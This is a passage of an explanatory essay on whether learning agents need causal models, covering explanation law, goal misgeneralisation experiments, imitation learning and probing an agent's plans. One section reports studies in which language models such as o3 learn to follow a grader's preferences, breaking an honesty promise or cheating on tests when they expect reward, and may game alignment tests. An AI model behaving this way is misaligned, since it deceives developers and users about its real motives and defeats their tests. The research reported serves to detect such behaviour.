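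Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour never lets an observer rule out any decision. Knowing some facts about the new patients may not be enough either. In one version of the example, the hospital knows that 90% of its new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, but the observer still cannot rule out either treatment. Predictions become even less certain if the agent has learned to pursue something that only correlates with the intended reward.

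These limits apply to an observer who only watches the agent. The investigator in Richens and Everitt's theorem could describe changed conditions to the agent and record what it chose. A hospital that knows about the second drug in advance, and can tell the agent about it, can also test what the agent would do. Bellot and colleagues' result is most worrying for changes that nobody thought to test.

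They also consider whether an observer can tell from an agent's behaviour if its decisions are fair under its model. They call a decision fair to a person if its expected benefit would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Suppose a decision brings people from one group an average benefit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's model could imply that the same people would have had any average benefit from 0 to 1 if they had belonged to the other group. The observer therefore can't conclude that the decision is unfair under the agent's model, or that it is even approximately fair.

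Behaviour gives slightly more information about harm, which Bellot and colleagues define as making someone worse off than another action would have. When half of patients recover with treatment and half recover without it, the agent's model could imply that treatment harms nobody or half of all patients, as in the two populations above. Their printed formula for other cases seems to contain an error, because it would count a treatment as harming everyone if all patients recovered with or without it. If p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without, the share of patients harmed lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). For the clinic, this gives a range from 0 to 0.30.

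A doctor's past prescriptions leave the same questions unanswered, but we can ask the doctor about them. Bellot and colleagues take their results as a reason to design or infer agents' world models, so that people don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

### What the law requires

European law entitles people to some explanation of automated decisions, but mostly of how an organisation reached them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, state their view and demand human intervention. Article 22 does not mention explanations, causal or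 otherwise, but Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

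The court's suggestion calls for a counterfactual about the scoring program, which the credit company can answer by changing the customer's recorded income and running the program again. The company doesn't have to show that higher income makes people more likely to pay their bills, or that refusing the contract helped anyone.

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which also covers decisions people make with the help of an AI system. The current text is in *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements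 of the decision taken". The right covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, except those that manage critical infrastructure. A program that recommends treatments will usually count as a medical device, which the Act regulates under a different annex, so Article 86 would probably not help the clinic's patients.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113* of the Act. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed other parts of it. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but the right it creates exists only for high-risk systems, so an organisation might argue that nobody can use it yet.

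None of these provisions requires a causal account of the decision's effects. A program that had learned to deny people a useful service, as the clinic's program learned to deny treatment, could comply with all of them. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. To challenge the clinic's program, a patient would need to know that it learned from records in which doctors had mostly treated severe cases. A list of the inputs that affected the decision would not reveal this.

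Deciding compensation does involve hindsight questions, but the law doesn't require the agent to answer them. The EU's revised 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product caused the damage, the directive lets a court presume that it did, provided the claimant shows this is likely. In the two-population case, a court could use this presumption to decide who pays without establishing what killed the patient.

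### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) replies that medicine has never required the kind of explanation that critics demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is sure why it works. Evidence that patients do better on these drugs justifies prescribing them. London argues that people should judge an AI system the same way, by testing how accurately and reliably it does the task they want it for.

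This is a good reply to the claim that an agent must know why its actions work. It applies to online learners, whose experiments provide the same kind of evidence as a drug trial. It does not apply to an agent that learned from confounded records and has not been tested in a trial, because such an agent lacks the kind of evidence that justifies prescribing lithium.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A policy can choose a different action for every kind of patient, so a trial of the policy averages over many different treatments. If the policy raised the recovery rate by 5 percentage points for 98% of patients and lowered it by 40 points for the other 2%, the trial would show an average gain of 4.1 points, and the harm to the small group could easily go unnoticed. A drug trial can miss such a group too, but knowing how a drug works helps doctors guess who is at risk. Knowing that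 aspirin reduces clotting, they can be careful with it before surgery without waiting for a trial in each kind of operation.

### Unreliable reasons from people and from graphs

People can be wrong about why they chose something, which matters because critics of black-box agents often compare them with a doctor who can give reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

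Choosing stockings differs from practising medicine, but there is little reason to think that medical training teaches people to observe the causes of their own choices. Requiring an agent to report exactly what produced its decision therefore holds it to a standard that doctors may not meet. Engineers can at least rerun the agent to check what caused its decision.

A doctor's stated reason is useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the doctor made the decision, because a colleague can check whether it justifies the choice. If a doctor withholds a drug because the patient's kidneys cannot clear it, a colleague can test the kidneys and look up how the body removes the drug. An agent that outputs only "do not treat" gives the colleague no such claim to check. The colleague can still look at how well the agent has done with similar patients, which is good evidence if there have been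 enough of them and conditions have not changed.

Someone with an explicit causal model can make such claims, but they may be false. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular beats were associated with a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs reduced them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

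Any doctor could have drawn the causal graph behind those prescriptions, with one arrow from the drug to irregular beats and another from irregular beats to death. It had no arrow for any other way the drug might kill. Being able to read the graph did not protect the patients, and it took a trial to find the mistake. Kern and colleagues accept that causal claims based on entirely speculative assumptions can do harm by giving people false confidence in a system. They say that causal assumptions nobody can verify should be a "red flag" against using a system for high-stakes decisions. This would rule out some systems with explicit causal models as well as many without them.

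### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) disputes that people must choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate readable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation matches nine decisions in ten, a person who receives it doesn't know whether it is right for their own decision. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

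Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person, but a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences predicts new arrests about as accurately. One rule predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences. A defendant can check whether the court has counted those offences correctly. Checking is much harder when the formula is secret, so a single typing error may go unnoticed.

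This shows that some black boxes are unnecessary, at least when the data are tables of meaningful variables. It is less clear how far the argument extends to reinforcement learning, where a simple rule can have complicated consequences over hundreds of steps. The rule "order more milk when fewer than five cartons are left" is easy to understand, but whether it is good depends on how quickly customers buy the milk and how long the supplier takes to deliver more.

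A model can also be readable without being causal. A program would learn the policy "treat nobody" from the clinic's records. That policy is as readable as a policy can be, so people who know how the clinic works can see that something is wrong with it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a similar case, in which a rule-learning program that studied pneumonia patients concluded that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because the hospital usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Neural networks had predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients, because a network might have learned the same pattern or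 similar ones without anyone being able to tell.

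## Whether learned policies keep working when conditions change

The asthma rule held only as long as the hospital kept sending asthma patients to intensive care. Many learned policies also depend on conditions that stayed the same throughout training and that nobody thought to vary.

The four positions begin to lead to different predictions when conditions change. If learning from one's own actions is enough, an agent should cope with the change or soon learn to. If good decisions need an explicit causal model, an agent without one should fail in ways that more of the same training doesn't fix. If capable agents already contain a causal model, the most skilful agents should cope best. The results depend heavily on which conditions change.

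| What changes | Example in a hospital | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | New thermometers report Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | The policy misreads the patient's state |
| Dynamics | Bacteria become resistant to a drug | Actions no longer have the effects the policy learned |
| What goes together with reward | The sickest patients move to another ward, and the policy had used the ward number as a sign of illness | The policy follows the ward number instead of the illness |
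| The goal | The hospital starts to count side effects as well as recoveries | The policy keeps pursuing the old goal |

Agents that fail when conditions change also differ in how much skill they keep. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. Only one order earned reward, and in training the agent often had a partner that visited the spheres in that order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully around every obstacle and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

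This skilful pursuit of the wrong goal is called goal misgeneralisation. It can do more damage than incompetence, because an agent that gets stuck rarely achieves anything harmful, and people are more likely to notice the failure.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a model-free method to train agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

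The reward was correct throughout, but it could not have prevented this failure, because going to the coin and going to the end required the same moves and earned the same 10 points in every training level. The agent couldn't separate the two goals by experimenting either, because its actions moved the character and never the coin. Schulte and Poupart's lemma holds in CoinRun, in that the agent could learn the correct effects of its actions in the levels it played, but the lemma doesn't cover levels unlike those. An algorithm that tried to draw a causal graph from the same games would face the same difficulty, since every coin it saw would be next to the end of the level.

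A test score can hide the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because many coins lie on the way. Shah and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

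Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent was pursuing instead. The agent consisted of an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The researchers made the wall passable, so an actor that was also aiming for the wall should have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. Although the two parts were trained together on the same reward, the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had learned to move right.

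Features other than position can also substitute for the intended goal. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was equally consistent with both goals.

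In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they had collected.

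This case differs from CoinRun because keys and reward were never perfectly matched in training. Collecting keys was just a good strategy when keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to collect keys because keys give more frequent signs of progress than chests do. If so, an agent can learn a substitute goal that doesn't perfectly fit the training reward, as long as the goal is easy to learn and pursuing it loses little reward during training.

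### How much variety separates the goals

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that an agent trained with the coin only in the last 20% of each level succeeded with coins anywhere in a level. The coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along each training level, and about a third of those levels still had it at the very end. Training didn't have to include the test conditions, as long as it gave the agent a reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

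But a little variety doesn't always work. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always reached the cheese.

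Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small amount of variety may fail. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and 10 of 1,000 training levels have the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end and misses those ten coins averages 0.99, when the best possible average is 1. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent. If the coin is elsewhere in 90% of later levels, the agent's average drops to 0.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the mistaken one is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

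Their alternative is to judge the agent by its regret on its worst level instead of its average regret. In the example, the agent's regret is 0 in 990 levels and 1 in the other ten, so its worst-case regret is 1, the maximum. A second program, called the adversary, finds levels where the agent's regret is high and gives the agent more of them to practise on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum is also within 0.01 of the best possible average, however the mixture of levels changes. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the new mixture contains only levels the adversary could have chosen.

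They compared this approach with ordinary training on a random sample of levels, in three kinds of maze:

- With cheese that was usually in a corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had it elsewhere. All the regret-based methods coped when only 1% did.
- With cheese that was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1% of levels to separate the two.
- With keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%. One of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

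The keys-and-chests result shows how much the approach depends on estimating regret. Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, which the adversary usually estimates as the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that level. In mazes with few chests, the agents rarely did well by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary passed over the levels that mattered. When the researchers calculated the true best score by solving each maze, the most flexible method coped with every nonzero share of those levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. A hospital can't calculate the best possible outcome for a patient in this way.

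The approach also requires someone to be able to produce the rare cases. When no training level separated the goals, regret-based training worked only if the adversary could create levels that did by editing others. The reward must also be right in these rare cases, which its designers are least likely to have thought about. Shah and colleagues point out that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, and that many features, such as the absence of a pandemic, always stay fixed throughout training.

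Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair an agent after training, without giving it any new reward. Their program used 50 levels in which the coin had been moved to generate two hypotheses about what had earned the reward: reaching the coin, or reaching the right-hand end of the level. It then showed a person one picture for each hypothesis, and the person chose the coin. After more training on an estimate of the reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. With no human choosing between the hypotheses, an agent that pursued an average of the two got it in 65.4%.

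This is still far from perfect, and Armstrong's employer owns the method, so outsiders cannot easily check how it forms its hypotheses. But the experiment shows that little information was missing. The person supplied one yes-or-no fact about what the designers wanted, and another billion training levels with the coin at the end would not have contained it.

### Learning after the change

An agent that keeps learning can still earn little for a long time after conditions change, even if it eventually learns that running past coins earns nothing. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that never stopped learning and earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and then earned almost nothing for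 a long time before it learned to leave enough standing.

Continued learning eventually solved the problem. But when the researchers changed the game so that trees could die out permanently, the agent still drove them to extinction and then had nothing left to learn from. In a hospital or a fishery, how quickly an agent detects a change may matter more than whether it eventually does.

An agent's own actions can change its conditions enough to make its policy fail, as the trees also show. Shah and colleagues found the same thing in a game with monsters, apples and shields. An agent earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. They trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it usually destroyed all the monsters, then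 kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it points. An agent trained on games of 100 steps didn't make this mistake, because it had also practised after the monsters were gone.

### Copying with too much information

An agent that learns by copying people can fail even if nothing around it changes, because it starts making the decisions itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this problem. One of its examples is a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

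Suppose the driver brakes for ten consecutive seconds in every hundred, and the brake light turns on and off one second late. A program that brakes whenever the light is on will disagree with the driver for one second when the braking starts and one second when it ends, so it will be right 98% of the time without using any information about the road. But when the program is driving, the light comes on only after the program has braked, so it will never start to brake.

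Without the light, the program would have to look for pedestrians and other cars, so here more information makes it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues found this effect in simple control tasks and Atari games, where copied policies played worse when the program could also see the player's previous action. They also point to driving experiments in which a program that could see the recent past predicted human drivers more accurately on held-out recordings but drove worse. Testing the program on more recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the light is just as good a predictor in those.

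To fix this, they trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs. Each subset represented a causal graph, a hypothesis about which inputs had caused the expert's actions. Ten inputs allow 1,024 hypotheses. To choose among them, the program either asked the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses led to different actions, or tried different hypotheses in the game and compared the rewards. A few questions or trial games recovered much of the lost performance.

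Defenders of either of the first two positions can cite this result. The program could not identify the correct causal graph from the recordings alone, as defenders of explicit causal models would predict, and it made good use of a set of candidate graphs. But nobody had to tell it which graph was correct, because it found out quickly by acting or by asking the expert about actions. The main obstacle to using the method in a hospital is that the trials involve letting possibly mistaken policies act. Asking the expert avoids this, provided the expert has time to answer and can judge situations from a description.

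### New dynamics and new tasks

When dynamics change, an agent sometimes does better if it trained without the change. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy ones, the game occasionally jumped to a state that the normal rules don't allow. They compared agents trained in the noisy game with agents trained in the ordinary game, testing both in the noisy one. In several variants of each game, the agents trained in the ordinary game scored higher, much as a tennis player might learn the strokes faster indoors.

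The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes. In some versions of Pac-Man, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. Training without noise did as well or better when both kinds of agent had tried mostly the same actions in the same situations, and worse when they had explored differently. They also report a correlation of 0.43 for Pac-Man between differences in exploration and the advantage of noise-free training. By their own definitions this correlation should be negative, so the comparison of groups is the better evidence.

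These agents mostly used simple tables of values and trained for only 1,000 games. With unlimited experience, an agent trained in the noisy game should do at least as well there as one trained without noise, so the experiment is about what agents learn from limited practice. It is evidence that a policy doesn't always fail when the dynamics differ from those in training, but it doesn't suggest that hospitals should train agents on unrealistically predictable patients.

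Agents trained on very varied tasks can learn to adapt when conditions change. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained on a vast range of computer-generated tasks in a 3D world, where hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. AdA then got several attempts at each new task with its weights frozen, so it had to rely on memory. On new tasks designed by people, it experimented, worked out the rules and adapted about as quickly as human players. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same ability on a much smaller scale, in their five-variable problems.

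AdA is a borderline case of model-free learning, because it was also trained to predict its own future rewards. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a clearer case. It used a standard model-free method to train an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated puzzles, in which the agent had to use motors and thrusters to make one coloured shape touch another. The agent then solved some puzzles designed by people at the first attempt. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) follows instructions in video games it was not trained on, but it is built on the language model Gemini and learned partly from recordings of human players, so it is weaker evidence of what an agent can learn from reward alone.

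Unlike the CoinRun agent, AdA and the Kinetix agent trained on tasks with different requirements, which they could see. An agent with a fixed habit, such as running right, would have failed most of those tasks. The CoinRun agent played 100,000 different levels, but only the obstacles varied, so it learned to get past obstacles. AdA's adaptation presumably has similar limits. Its test tasks were new combinations of familiar kinds of objects and rules, so success on them gives little reason to expect success when something that was the same in every training task changes.

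### Language models that aim at the grader

Companies train language models with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, usually with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's work. A model could earn high scores by doing what its users and developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking.

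Reward-seeking is easily confused with reward hacking, which means earning a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. An agent in a boat-racing game that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking reward in this sense because it has no concept of a grader. A language model that decides against rigging a test because a grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without hacking it. The model does what its developers intended, so nobody could tell from its behaviour that it had a different reason.

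To detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to change what each copy believed about the grader. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents covered the leadership's preference too because a model taught only about the grader might infer that the leadership wanted the same thing. The researchers kept these preferences out of the prompt, since a capable model may recognise that as a test.

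They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
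| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern extended to harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with users, developers or the law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, training made little difference. In a separate test, extra training that taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

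This is good evidence that training made these versions of o3 more sensitive to what they believed the grader would reward, but weaker evidence about other models. The released o3 had further training, the tests mostly concerned coding, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. A first attempt to repeat the result in another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the model, its training or the details of the method.

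Højmark and colleagues suggest that training might have this effect because working out what the grader wants is a strategy that scores well in many environments. They therefore expect continued training to make models more likely to find this strategy and rely on it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like that of Højmark and colleagues, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

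A simple calculation suggests that the variety of tasks matters too. If 10,000 practice attempts are split evenly among ten kinds of task, training can reinforce a habit that works on only one kind up to 1,000 times, compared with ten times if there are 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works on every kind can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case. Variety therefore favors general strategies, like AdA's habit of experimenting, over narrow habits, like running to the right. By the same reasoning, it should also favor reward-seeking.

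*Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales. A toy model can't show how close real training is to that boundary.

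This complicates the remedy that worked in CoinRun. There, the researchers could move the coin and still reward the agent for reaching it. With a language model, what the developers want differs from what the grader rewards only on tasks where the grader rewards the wrong thing, and training on those tasks teaches the model to follow the grader. When the grader is right, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model earn the same score, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the range of tasks may not be enough. Regret-based training wouldn't help either, because it relies on the reward being correct in cases where the goals differ.

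Some evidence suggests that reinforcement can also spread good behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI reported that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved their results on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model gpt-oss-20b, and found that the trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with a harmful persona. They got much weaker results on other models, and suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. The better test scores are encouraging, but they could also come from a model getting better at recognising what alignment tests reward.

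### What the agents had to be taught

Skill in the training environment and the number of training levels were both poor predictors of success after a change. The agents that succeeded had usually trained on tasks where pursuing the wrong goal lowered their reward often enough to matter, and where the reward was still correct in those cases. Having a memory and several attempts also helped agents with new tasks.

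These results cast doubt on the claim that learning from one's own actions is enough. The claim holds for conditions the agent can explore by acting, but the CoinRun agent could not move the coin, and the agent that chopped down trees learned only after it had done the damage. In the claim's defense, varied training fixed most of these failures without giving any agent a causal graph.

Choosing what to vary in training required causal knowledge. Shah and colleagues moved the coin because they knew that the coin, not the end of the level, was supposed to earn the reward. That knowledge went into the design of the training instead of the agent. The results therefore support a modest version of the case for explicit models, in which engineers need an account of which features that occur together in training might separate in new conditions, even if the agent doesn't. A causal model estimated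 from the original CoinRun levels would not have helped the agent.

The evidence for the view that capable agents already contain a causal model is mixed. AdA's adaptation fits this view well. The CoinRun agent doesn't contradict the theorems, because they apply only to agents that can handle the changes under which it fails. But it does show that an agent can know a great deal about how its world works, including how to jump over a monster, without learning what its reward depends on. People who see only the agent's skill may overestimate its causal knowledge.

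The o3 experiment gives the most support to critics who say that these agents cannot justify their choices. When both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the early version broke its promise 24% of the time and the late version 9%. From those figures alone, a tester would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. Only deliberately changing the model's beliefs showed how much of that honesty depended on the grader.

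## Whether outsiders can recover the reasons for a learned choice

Investigators can study other agents' reasons much as Højmark and colleagues studied o3's. An account of an agent's reasons is a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the choice changes.

Suppose a hospital program withholds a drug from an 85-year-old with weak kidneys. If every patient over 80 in the records had weak kidneys, age and kidney function explain the program's past choices equally well. An investigator can separate the two explanations by giving the program an invented record of an 85-year-old with healthy kidneys and checking whether it still withholds the drug. It is harder to know which hypothesis to test when an agent has thousands of inputs or plans many steps ahead, and several methods try to suggest one.

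| Method | What the investigator needs | What it produces | How to test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing internal activity | Access to the network and a guess about what it encodes | The plan the agent seems to be forming | Alter the encoded plan and see whether the agent follows the new one |
| Copying the policy into a decision tree | Many of the agent's choices, and ideally its Q-values | Readable conditions for each action | Look for situations where the tree and the agent choose differently |
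| Saliency maps | The agent's inputs and outputs | A picture of which parts of the input affect the output | Change the highlighted object and see whether the agent acts differently |
| Causal analysis of a planner | The planner's states, probabilities and rewards | Facts that would have changed the action had they been different | Change those facts and run the planner again |
| Reading written reasoning | The text a model writes before it acts | Stated reasons | Change a stated reason and run the model again |
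| Asking the agent | An agent trained to answer questions | Answers about what it believes | Compare the answers with facts its trainers could not see |

### Reading plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a good game for looking for plans because one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent that moves around an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The agent was trained on 250 million moves, and its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

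The researchers began by guessing that a Sokoban plan would contain two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers had to watch the rest of the game to label a square correctly.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that calculate weighted sums of the numbers inside a network. For each square, a probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. It had five possible answers and therefore 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity. Those did far worse, so the agent's own computation must have supplied much of the information about its future moves.

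The researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The routes grew as the network computed, some forward from a box and some backward from a target. In some levels the agent first formed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five moves of a game, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

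This evidence is only correlational, since a network can hold information without using it to choose. The researchers therefore changed the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe had learned a pattern of activity for every answer. The researchers added the pattern for "never" at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

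| Layer altered | Agent's own route, probe's patterns | Agent's own route, random patterns | Route of a box, probe's patterns | Route of a box, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes diverted the agent too, and their success rates varied widely from one set to another. But the probe's patterns worked much more often, and they made the agent follow a specific route that was worse than its usual one. This is strong evidence that the agent's moves depend on the plan the researchers read from its network.

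The method can find only the reasons that somebody thinks to look for. Bush and colleagues looked for facts about single squares because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, and because this network stores separate numbers for each square. They could also label as many examples as they wanted by letting the agent play. At the clinic, an investigator would need severity records for some patients to test whether a network had worked out how ill each patient was. The researchers found similar plans in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

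The probes show which target the agent plans to push a box onto, but not why it prefers that target.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a policy that people can read. It begins with a yes-or-no test, such as whether fewer than five cartons are left, and each answer leads to another test or to an action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that approximate an agent's policy with a tree and then examine the tree to see which facts matter most.

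Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a well-known method of this kind, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). A tree trained only on the network's own games could make a mistake that leads to a situation the network never reached, where the tree would have no example to follow. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and trains a new tree with those examples included, repeating the process many times.

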